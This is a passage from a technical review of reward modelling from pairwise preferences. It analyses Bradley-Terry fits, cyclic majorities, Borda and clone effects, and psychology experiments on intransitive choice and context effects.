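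Bob's advisor also violates the moderate condition, which implies the triangle inequality. If P(A≻C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, then the sum of those two minus P(A≻C) is at most the larger one, which can't exceed 1.

*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) measures how restrictive each condition is. With five options, weak stochastic transitivity allows about 12% of all combinations of choice probabilities, and the triangle inequality allows about 5%. With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy every triangle inequality can come from a mixture of orders. With six or more, further conditions apply, and with eight there are at least 488 million inequalities.

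The table shows which conditions each model guarantees.

| Model | Product rule | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thurstone, Case V | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thurstone, unequal dispersions | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Any mixture of orders | no | no | no | no | yes |

A failure of weak stochastic transitivity rules out a single scale but does not show that anyone has intransitive preferences. This distinction complicates laboratory tests of individual choice and matters at least as much for preference datasets, which pool many people's judgments.

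### A population whose majorities cycle

Consider a population of raters and three responses, A, B and C. Every rater has a consistent ranking:

| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25% | A, B, C |
| 40% | B, C, A |
| 30% | C, A, B |
| 5% | C, B, A |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B in 55% of choices. Likewise, B beats C in 65% and C beats A in 75%. These majorities form a cycle, so no scores can match all three, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

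The choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality, as they must: 0.55 + 0.65 − 0.25 is 0.95, which is below the limit of 1. But they badly break the product rule, whose left side is 0.268 and right side is 0.039.

Suppose a developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair and fits a Bradley-Terry model. The fit makes each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 25% of those with C, an average of 40%. B and C each average 55%. B and C therefore get equal scores, and A's score is about 0.41 lower. With these scores, the model predicts that A beats B 40% of the time, B beats C 50% and C beats A 60%.

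Each prediction is 15 percentage points too low. The errors are equal because the fit must match the observed total wins for each of A, B and C. If it predicts too few wins for A over B, it must predict the same number of extra wins for A over C, and the same applies to B and C. Removing the cycle this way reverses the majority for A over B and turns a clear preference for B over C into a tie.

### What the fit converges to

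Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general account of such fits. They start from the stored triples instead of assuming that raters have scores in mind. A Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly if each response to a prompt can be assigned a positive number so that, for any two responses, the number of triples in which the first won divided by the number in which it lost equals the first response's assigned number divided by the second's.

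One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing responses independently for each prompt. Suppose a response y has probability p₊(y) of appearing as the winner and p₋(y) of appearing as the loser. The odds that y beats another response z are then

p₊(y) · p₋(z) / ( p₊(z) · p₋(y) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)). A response that wins three times as often as it loses has a score of log 3, or about 1.1.

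A developer can arrange this independence by using one program to write good responses and another to write bad ones. The scores then describe the difference between the two programs' output, which human raters may not care about. Independence clearly fails if someone creates each winning response by editing the losing one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning that the model may not fit, but dependent data can still have Bradley-Terry choice probabilities. The theorem implies only that some independent dataset would have the same probabilities.

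When no scores fit exactly, training still has a well-defined target. The Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With enough data, training therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation (a projection) to the raters' choice probabilities on the pairs the developer collected.

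The weights can determine the ranking. The table shows the fitted choice probabilities for the population with cyclic majorities when the developer collects a tenth as many comparisons of one pair as of each other pair.

| Comparisons collected | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' actual choices | 55% | 65% | 75% | none |
| Equal numbers | 40% | 50% | 60% | B and C tie, then A |
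| Few of A with C | 51% | 61% | 38% | A, B, C |
| Few of A with B | 20% | 61% | 71% | B, C, A |
| Few of B with C | 51% | 28% | 71% | C, A, B |

The fit's errors fall mostly on the rarely compared pair, and the majorities on the other two pairs set the order. Any of the three responses can therefore come first, depending on which pair is rare, even though no rater has changed their mind. If the choices obeyed the product rule, enough data on any connected set of pairs would recover the same scores, however the comparisons were divided among those pairs.

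Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on two artificial sets of preferences. The first followed a Bradley-Terry model, and the second did not but had the same closest Bradley-Terry approximation. With 131,072 triples, the scores learned from both sets were close to the same target. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second. More data brought the learned scores closer to the best available ones, but on the second set even those couldn't reproduce the choices.

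They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on SHP and 74% and 75% for the models trained on two datasets that focus more on safety. SHP produced smaller gaps between scores than the safety datasets, but its comparisons covered more of the differences that mattered in the test. The test labels came from another reward model, so this experiment is better evidence about coverage than about whether human choices fit a scale.

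Once the policy writes responses unlike those in the data, the best scores for the pairs that raters saw may not be the best for the new responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the links between machine learning and voting theory, cites Dai and Fleisig's related point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes as developers collect data.

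The cyclic part of the choices, which no scores can reproduce, may be small. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* measures it in about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, whereas sampling noise alone would give about 2.5%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though the evidence weakened when ties counted as half a win each. The best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and part of that loss came from noise. But these votes compare whole models over many prompts, and averaging over prompts could either create cycles or hide them.

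### Hidden context and Borda scores

The population with cyclic majorities also illustrates what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Here it is the rater's group. In other cases it could be the rater's mood, or which of two sets of instructions the rater was following.

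They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates, whatever the hidden context is. As before, the fit matches each response's expected win rate to its observed one. The expected win rate rises with the score, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a network flexible enough to give each response any score. When some pairs are compared more often than others, the ranking can depart from the Borda scores, as the last table shows.

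The name comes from the Borda voting rule. A known weakness of this rule, noted in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, is that it can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a majority vote. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example where this happens without any cycle. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. A beats both rivals and has an average win rate of 60%, but the fit puts B first because its large margin over C raises its average to 64%.

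In that example, A really is the best response, B is second and C is last. C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A, so raters make more mistakes comparing C with A than with B. The ranking is therefore wrong even though most raters prefer the better response in each pair.

Raters might also disagree about how much better one response is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that mentioning the grants lowers an answer's usefulness by 1 point for each high-income user and raises it by 20 points for each low-income user. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning the grants raises average usefulness by 3.2 points. But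 an answer that mentions them loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, so the reward model scores it lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit orders responses by their average value when each response's value varies around its average independently and with the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. Essentially the same conditions make strong stochastic transitivity hold. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the order of the averages in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

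Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with only two annotators and two responses, the error in estimating the annotators' average reward can be arbitrarily large, even if each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model. If one annotator almost always picks the first response and the other almost always picks the second, their combined choices split about evenly. That split would barely change if the first annotator's preference were a hundred times stronger.

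Whether the average is the right target is a separate question. Borda scores give less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. In the population with cyclic majorities, B and C tie at 55%. Suppose a quarter of the raters who rank B first, or 10% of the population, falsely report that they prefer A to C. C's average falls to 50% and A's rises to 45%, so B wins outright, even though the false reports don't involve B. But if every rater who ranks B first did the same, A, the response they like least, would win with 60%.

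Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on real data from Anthropic, comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of the prompts, compared with 52% for the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25% for the model trained on both. The combined data don't identify which standard each rater was applying, so the model has to use one score for both. The result is consistent with the Borda theorem, but many other ways of averaging the two standards would also give a rate between 4% and 52%.

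### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score is an average over the other responses in the data, so it depends on which responses are included. In the earlier population with cyclic majorities, adding a near-copy of C that raters can't tell apart from the original makes B the winner. B beats both versions of C with 65%, so its average rises to 58%, while C's average falls to 53% because it only ties with its copy. Adding a copy of A instead makes C the winner, because C beats both versions of A with 75% and its average rises to 62%.

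Voting theorists call such copies clones. Procaccia and colleagues require a reward-learning method to be robust to approximate clones, meaning that adding a response very similar to an existing one should barely change any score if the choice proportions in the data match the population's. They prove that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large scores, fails this test. Near-duplicates could easily enter a dataset, because language models often write similar answers to the same prompt and crowdworkers may return to the same popular topics.

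They remedy this by giving each response a weight. The method represents responses as points in a space, with similar responses close together, and a response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two near-copies split the weight that one would have had. The method multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, and the fitted scores then rank responses by a weighted average win rate. This change makes the method provably robust to near-copies, as long as each annotator gives similar responses similar rewards.

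The researchers tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris." OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art had the highest after the researchers added clones. The weighted method gave nearly the same rewards on both datasets.

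The researchers built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they say it doesn't indicate how common clones are in practice. The weights also depend on the measure of similarity. Two answers that differ by a single "not" might be close together in the space even though raters would see them as opposites, and the guarantee would not cover such a pair.

### When the fit respects majorities

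Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if its reward models can ignore majorities. Their answer assumes that developers collect exactly one label for each pair of responses to a prompt, because collecting two would double the cost. The observed proportion for each pair is then 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score is its share of wins.

They prove that, under this assumption, a response that won all its comparisons gets the highest score, and that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores follow it. B could overtake A in the earlier example only because the fit used the size of B's 88% majority over C, which a single label doesn't record.

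But the theorem concerns the majority in the labels, which may differ from the majority among raters. If a different rater labels each of the three pairs in that example, A wins both of its comparisons only about 36% of the time, even though most raters would prefer it in each. In the population with cyclic majorities, three labels from three random raters form a cycle about 31% of the time, and the fit then gives all three responses the same score. Otherwise the fit returns the ranking the labels form. If one rater labels all three pairs, as InstructGPT's labelers did by ranking several responses at once, the fit returns that rater's ranking.

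The argument also treats each response as having its own free score, but a real reward model pools labels from many similar pairs. If it is trained on a thousand nearly identical comparisons with one label each, it learns the proportion of raters who chose each way. The size of the majority and the Borda ranking then matter again. The defense is therefore strongest for a small set of distinct responses and weaker for a network trained on a large dataset.

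Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental," a side effect of limited budgets. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair and training on the result as a single label. The fit then ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. If one response beats every other by majority vote (a Condorcet winner), it always ranks first.

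The vote discards the size of each majority, so the gaps between scores no longer estimate how often raters would choose one response over another. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, nothing limits the gaps unless the developer penalizes large scores. The vote also can't resolve a cycle. In the population with cyclic majorities, each response beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three tie, even though A loses to C by 75% to 25% and beats B by only 55% to 45%.

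## Laboratory tests of whether individual choices are transitive

Every rater in the population with cyclic majorities had a consistent ranking. Psychologists have tested whether one person's choices can form a cycle. If they can, a scalar reward may fail to represent even a single rater, and dividing raters into like-minded groups won't solve the problem.

### A sensible rule that produces cycles

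Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes an employer who judges job applicants by intelligence and experience. The employer cares far more about intelligence but knows that intelligence test scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one.

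Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match, except that a near match is enough. The table shows three applicants' scores in multiples of the threshold, ε.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2ε | 6ε |
| Y | 3ε | 4ε |
| Z | 4ε | 2ε |

X and Y differ in intelligence by only one threshold, so the employer chooses X, who has more experience. The employer chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But Z is more intelligent than X by two thresholds, so the employer chooses Z over X. The three choices are intransitive, even though the employer has made no mistakes and has not changed their mind.

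Several earlier experiments had found no significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity, which requires a person's majority choices to fit a single ranking. Tversky thought researchers were unlikely to find cycles unless they built the options around a specific rule.

### Tversky's gambles and college applicants

For the first experiment, Tversky designed five gambles that paid a prize or nothing.

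| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc. This made prizes easy to compare and similar chances hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the chances were similar and the one with the better chance when they were far apart.

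Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a screening test, and the eight whose choices showed this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering earlier choices. After each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but chose E over A 85% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test rejected transitivity at the .05 level for five of them. The test rejected the lexicographic semiorder for only one student. Another student described that rule almost exactly in an interview. When asked whether the rule might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't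 sure.

Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, not how common they are. The spacing of the gambles mattered. Of 36 new students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, compared with 6 when Tversky widened the gaps between the chances and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes. The criterion was lenient, since someone flipping a coin for every choice would meet it about 16% of the time, or about 6 students in 36.

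The second experiment is closer to judging texts. Another 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants, each described by a chart of percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. For each of the 15 students who passed a screening test, Tversky estimated how large a gap in intellectual ability had to be to decide the choice, and he created new applicant profiles around that threshold. In the main test, 30.7% of the triples of applicants were cyclic. Chance variation would have produced about 19.9% if weak stochastic transitivity held, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%.

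However, the instructions came close to suggesting the rule, because the students read in them that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the ranks might not be perfectly reliable. None of the fifteen realized that their choices had been intransitive, and a few asked to see the records.

### Comparing options one attribute at a time

The lexicographic semiorder ignores some of the information about the options. Tversky also gives a more general account, the additive difference model, in which cycles can arise even when a person uses all of it. The person compares options x and y on each attribute i and finds the difference in subjective value, δᵢ. An increasing function φᵢ turns this difference into an advantage or a disadvantage, with φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ). The person then adds up the results and prefers x if

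φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0

If every φ is a straight line, the sum equals a total for x minus a total for y. Each option then has its own score, so cycles are impossible.

Curved functions can prevent this. Suppose three chatbot responses score 0, 1 and 2 for accuracy and 2, 1 and 0 for friendliness. A rater squares differences in accuracy, multiplies differences in friendliness by 1.5, and goes by the larger result. The first and second responses are one point apart on each attribute, as are the second and third. Friendliness therefore outweighs accuracy by 1.5 to 1 in both comparisons, and the rater prefers the first response to the second and the second to the third. The first and third are two points apart, so accuracy outweighs friendliness by 4 to 3, and the rater prefers the third to the first.

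Tversky proves that with three or more attributes, the model guarantees transitive preferences only if every φ is linear. With two attributes, the functions can be curved, but one must be a stretched or compressed copy of the other. With one attribute, preferences are always transitive. The lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case of the model in which one function is zero until the difference passes the threshold.

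People have good reasons to compare options one attribute at a time. It is easier to judge which of two candidates is more intelligent than to add one candidate's intelligence to their emotional stability, and an advantage for one candidate can cancel a similar advantage for the other. Tversky expected people to score each option separately when they see the options one at a time, and to compare the options on each attribute when they see the attributes one at a time.

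His everyday example is a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089. The buyer agrees to power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras, because each adds little to the price. The car ends up costing $2,593, and the buyer may then prefer the basic model, since all the extras together don't seem worth $504.

### Did Tversky's students have intransitive preferences?

In 1985 the psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution for his test. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities. When the data violate them, the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what the condition allows, so the usual chi-square distribution doesn't apply. With the correct distribution, only one of the eight students significantly violated the condition. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations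 of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of this correction.

They also objected, more basically, that a changing ranking can look like an intransitive preference, as with the advisor who taught in a different building each day. So they tested whether a mixture of orders could explain each student's choices. For five gambles, this means testing whether the choice proportions satisfy the triangle inequalities. The proportions for six of the eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one student's did so significantly.

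Later analyses were less favorable to transitivity. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report in *Violations of transitive preference* that newer methods yield three significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity. They also describe a 2014 analysis in which Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The table shows how many of the eight students violated each condition according to each analysis.

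| Analysis | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 5 | – |
| Iverson and Falmagne | 1 | – |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | – | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | 3 | – |

For the student who chose E over A 85% of the time, Regenwetter and colleagues' test gave a p-value of .34, so the data did not rule out a mixture of orders. The Bayes factor, however, gave strong evidence against one. The two results are compatible, because a high p-value does not show that a model is right or that it predicts better than its rivals. Still, they suggest that even with 20 choices per pair, the answer can depend on the statistical method.

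Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalyzed 107 datasets that pooled choices from many people. Twelve fell outside the mixture model, four of them significantly, and chance would produce about five significant results in 107 tests. This is good evidence that mixtures of rankings can describe groups, but weaker evidence about individuals, because people who cycle in opposite directions can cancel each other out when their choices are pooled.

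For their own experiment, they recruited 18 students without screening them. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair from three sets: Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as movie rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, 18 fell outside the mixture model, but only two did so significantly, both from the same student.

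In simulations, their test rejected 76.6% of 1,000 sets of choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the model. The test could easily have missed someone whose choice probabilities were only slightly outside the model.

### Separating errors from preferences

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but objects to the triangle inequality as a test. Suppose a person compares A, B and C in 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 reverses all three choices. Every round contains a cycle, yet the overall proportions satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 is 0.98, which is below the limit of 1. The advisor's transitive rankings gave almost the same proportions.

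Birnbaum therefore wants researchers to analyze the pattern of choices within each round. Nobody can do this for Tversky's students, because only their overall proportions survive. This analysis can affect the conclusion about an individual participant. One of Regenwetter and colleagues' participants repeated the same cycle among four of the gambles in 12 of 20 rounds, although the mixture test was nonsignificant (p = .09). Birnbaum cautions that the repetition might still be due to chance, since there were five ways to pick four gambles out of five.

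The mixture test also assumes that each choice is an independent draw from the person's rankings. Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 participants, choices tended to be more alike in rounds closer together in time, so people's preferences seem to drift during an experiment.

His alternative is the true-and-error model. A person has fixed true preferences within a block of trials, which may or may not be transitive, and sometimes chooses against them in error. Each pair has its own error rate, e. If the person judges the same pair twice in one block, the two choices differ when exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Reversals in 32% of cases therefore imply an error rate of 20%. This estimate doesn't depend on whether preferences are transitive.

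Repeating the choices helps separate true cycles from accidental ones. Suppose someone truly ranks A above B above C and has a 10% error rate on every pair. They would show a cycle 9% of the time, either by making an error only on A against C or by making errors on both of the other pairs but not that one. The chance of showing the same cycle in two rounds is only about 0.7%. At the same error rate, someone whose true preferences form a cycle would show that cycle in both rounds about 53% of the time.

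Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used the method with Tversky's gambles and much larger groups. When they gave the chances of winning as numbers, only 5 of 417 students repeated the predicted cycle among A, C and E, and 5 repeated the opposite one. Using the model, they estimated that about 5% of these students had truly intransitive preferences, as did about 1% of another group of 327 who saw prizes 100 times as large. The model did not fit either group well, apparently because some students made many more errors than others. Allowing for this in the larger group reduced the estimate from about 5% to 3%.

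Cycles were more common when people saw only pie charts. The estimate was about 6% among the 361 people in that condition, compared with 1% to 2% when numbers accompanied the charts. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that these cycles arise because people with otherwise transitive preferences can misperceive two similar slices as identical and then decide by the prize.

They also found evidence against the lexicographic semiorder. Participants chose between a safe gamble that paid $4.25 or $3.25 and a risky one that paid $7.25 or $1.25. The chance of winning the larger prize was the same for both gambles. Someone following the rule would ignore that shared chance and make the same choice whether it was 5% or 95%. Instead, nearly everyone preferred the safe gamble at 5% and the risky one at 95%. Of the 37 people who met Tversky's screening criterion, 26 switched this way every time.

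Ranyard and colleagues asked which rule best describes the choices that look cyclic. They fitted two models to Tversky's data and four replications. In one, the log odds of choosing the larger prize change linearly with the distance between the gambles. In the other, they jump at a threshold, as in a lexicographic semiorder. For the student who preferred E to A, the linear model gives an 82% chance of choosing the larger prize when the gambles are one step apart, then 64%, 40% and 20% for two, three and four steps. These probabilities form a cycle, and the model has only two parameters to describe ten choice proportions.

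The straight-line model did significantly better than the threshold model for about 20% of all participants, which suggests that at least some people weigh both attributes instead of ignoring small differences. For two-thirds of the participants for whom the researchers could make predictions, the best model violated weak stochastic transitivity. Some of the experiments had selected people likely to cycle, so these shares don't estimate rates in the general population. The straight-line model is also a simple additive difference model, and Birnbaum and Gutierrez found a switch between safe and risky gambles that contradicts all such models. The straight-line model may describe how people choose between Tversky's gambles but not how they choose more generally.

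### Lotteries designed to cycle

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) found cycles far more often with lotteries based on a paradox that the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described in 1959. Suppose a fund manager earns a bonus for picking whichever of two portfolios makes more money. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B always pays $3 million. Portfolio C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

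A beats B whenever A pays $4 million, which is 2/3 of the time. B beats C whenever C pays $2 million, also 2/3 of the time. C beats A whenever C pays $5 million, or when C pays $2 million and A pays $1 million, so the probability that C beats A is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3), or 5/9. To maximize the chance of a bonus, the manager should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Butler and Pogrebna adapted the idea into ten sets of three lotteries and added a control set like those in older experiments. One hundred students chose between the lotteries in every pair, ranked the three lotteries in each set, and later repeated both tasks. They played one of their choices for real money.

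Across the ten sets, 26.5% of the triples of choices were cycles, compared with 6% in the control set. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, so the average alone proves little, but the cycles were too concentrated and too repeatable to be random. In the most cyclic set, lottery X had equal chances of paying £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z had equal chances of paying £27, £5 or £5. The students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% and X over Z 73%. In the first round, 59 of the 100 students showed this cycle, and 26 of them repeated it in the second.

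A mixture of rankings does not easily explain these proportions. They violate the triangle inequality, since 0.645 + 0.715 − 0.27 is 1.09, which is above the limit of 1. If people drew a new ranking for each choice, at most 30% could show the same cycle, and if they kept one ranking for all three choices, only errors could create cycles. The students who were more consistent between rounds also had more cycles, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the others.

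The theory behind the lotteries did less well, because most cycles ran in the opposite direction from the one produced by choosing whichever lottery is more likely to pay more. Butler and Pogrebna had anticipated that two opposing tendencies might operate, but the paradox was more useful for finding cycles than for explaining them. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, points out that the common cycle fits an additive difference model in which large differences count disproportionately, like the squared differences in accuracy above.

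Birnbaum's reanalysis found convincing evidence of true cycles in three of the eleven sets, where an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of students had cyclic preferences. Cycles in this direction averaged 18% across all the sets. The model fitted the most cyclic set badly. Between rounds, 33 students abandoned the common cycle and only 13 took it up, perhaps because the ranking task had made them order the lotteries consistently. The model fitted the other two sets well, so its estimates for them are more trustworthy.

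Small changes to the lotteries could remove most of the cycles. Butler and Pogrebna took the set of lotteries that had produced the most cycles, swapped the lowest payoffs of X and Z, and raised Z's top prize to £30 to compensate. The number of cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

### Designing a test of transitivity

To test whether a rater's preferences among A, B and C are transitive, the same rater must judge all three pairs. If the dataset contains only A against B and B against C, the choices can't form a cycle. If different raters judge the three pairs, a cycle may just reflect their different rankings.

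The same rater should also judge each pair at least twice, with other comparisons in between and the display order reversed. Birnbaum and Gutierrez found that people slightly favored whichever gamble appeared second, and reversing the order can expose this bias. The researcher should keep the full pattern of choices from each round as well as the overall proportions, since different patterns can produce the same proportions.

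Raters should be able to say two options are equally good. Regenwetter and colleagues note that a forced choice makes an indifferent person look as if they have a strict preference. Someone who is indifferent among three options and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, even though indifference is transitive.

Counting cycles is a poor substitute for modeling errors. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 would create 100. Cycle counts were also misleading in their experiment, where twelve sets of choices that the mixture model could explain contained more cycles than one of the two sets it could not.

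Cycle counts also become less informative as the number of options grows. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine responses at a time. With nine responses, at most 36% of triples can be cyclic, while coin flips would make 25% cyclic on average. Tversky therefore recommends testing a few well-chosen options many times rather than many options a few times.

### From gambles to texts

Raters may apply a similar threshold rule to chatbot responses. A rater may care most about accuracy but be unable to detect small differences in it. That rater would choose the more accurate response when the difference is clear and otherwise choose by style. Three responses, each slightly less accurate but better in style than the one before, could then produce a cycle, as the job applicants did.

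But researchers carefully spaced the gambles and applicants to produce such cycles, and a language model's responses to a prompt will seldom be spaced so neatly. How raters read may also matter. By Tversky's reasoning, someone who reads two long answers one after the other is more likely to form a separate impression of each, which favors a single scale. Annotation guidelines that have raters compare accuracy, then tone, then safety would favor comparison by attribute. The gamble experiments therefore show that one person's choices can form cycles, but the rates they found can't be applied to texts.

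Judgments of texts may also contain more errors than choices between gambles. If an error rate of 16% explained all the disagreement among InstructGPT's labelers, a labeler with perfectly transitive preferences would still produce a cycle in about 13% of triples. Repeating comparisons would help identify cycles caused by error, but people remember a distinctive answer more easily than a gamble, so their second judgment may copy the first.

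The car buyer's mistake is perhaps the most relevant to model development. A developer who compares each new version of a model only with the previous one could accept a series of small losses in accuracy in exchange for more appealing style. Raters might prefer every new version to its predecessor and still prefer the original to the latest one. None of these experiments tested model versions, but a developer could check for this problem by also comparing the newest version with much older ones.

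## Laboratory tests of context effects and unstable preferences

A rater can make transitive choices and still have no fixed scale. The rater's preference between two responses may depend on which other responses are shown or on how the question is asked. Psychologists have tested for both influences, mostly with consumer products and gambles.

### One number per option

A choice model has simple scalability if it gives each option one number, and the chance of choosing an option rises with its own number and falls as the other options' numbers rise. Noguchi and Stewart (2018) explain in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* that such models imply independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If people choose A more often than B when only those two are available, they must still do so when C is added. Luce's axiom is stricter because it also requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay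 the same.

Regularity requires only that adding an option not raise the probability of choosing an existing one. *Deviations of rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2020) calls it the weakest form of IIA. Every mixture of rankings satisfies it, because a ranking that puts A above both B and C also puts A above B. If people have different but stable rankings, a new option can take more choices from A than from B, but it can't add choices to either. A violation of regularity is therefore evidence that the rankings change with the options available.

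### Debreu's recordings and elimination by aspects

The example of the car and the two buses is a later version of an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, a listener chooses among a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. Suppose the listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording 60% of the time and has no preference between the conductors. In Luce's model, Debussy is then worth 1.5 times as much as each Beethoven recording, so the chance of picking it from all three is 1.5 / (1.5 + 1 + 1), or 43%. The model therefore predicts that adding the second Beethoven recording makes the listener choose Beethoven more often than Debussy. A real listener would presumably still pick Debussy about 60% of the time.

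Tversky replied in 1972 with a model called elimination by aspects, which treats each option as a bundle of weighted aspects. The person picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share have no effect, because they can't eliminate anything.

Suppose the Debussy recording's aspects have a total weight of 6. The two Beethoven recordings share aspects with a total weight of 3.8, and each also has unique aspects with a weight of 0.2. The listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording with a probability of 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%. With all three available, the total weight is 10.2, so the listener picks Debussy 59% of the time and each Beethoven recording about 21%. Almost all of the second Beethoven recording's share would otherwise have gone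 to the first.

Similarity can also matter when there are only two options. Suppose response B is a copy of response A with one error corrected, and response C is a completely different answer. Suppose also that raters choose B over A 95% of the time and split evenly between A and C. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that they also choose B over C 95% of the time. In Tversky's model, the correction strongly affects the choice between A and B because they share everything else, but it barely affects the choice between B and C.

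Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, argue that no scale can fit an option that is worse than one rival in every respect but not worse than another. The option never beats the first rival, so it must lie infinitely far below that rival on the scale. But it sometimes beats the second, so it must lie a finite distance from that one, and the two rivals are a finite distance apart. Preference datasets in which someone creates the winning response by editing the losing one consist of comparisons like the one with the first rival, so they may greatly exaggerate how much the edit matters against other answers.

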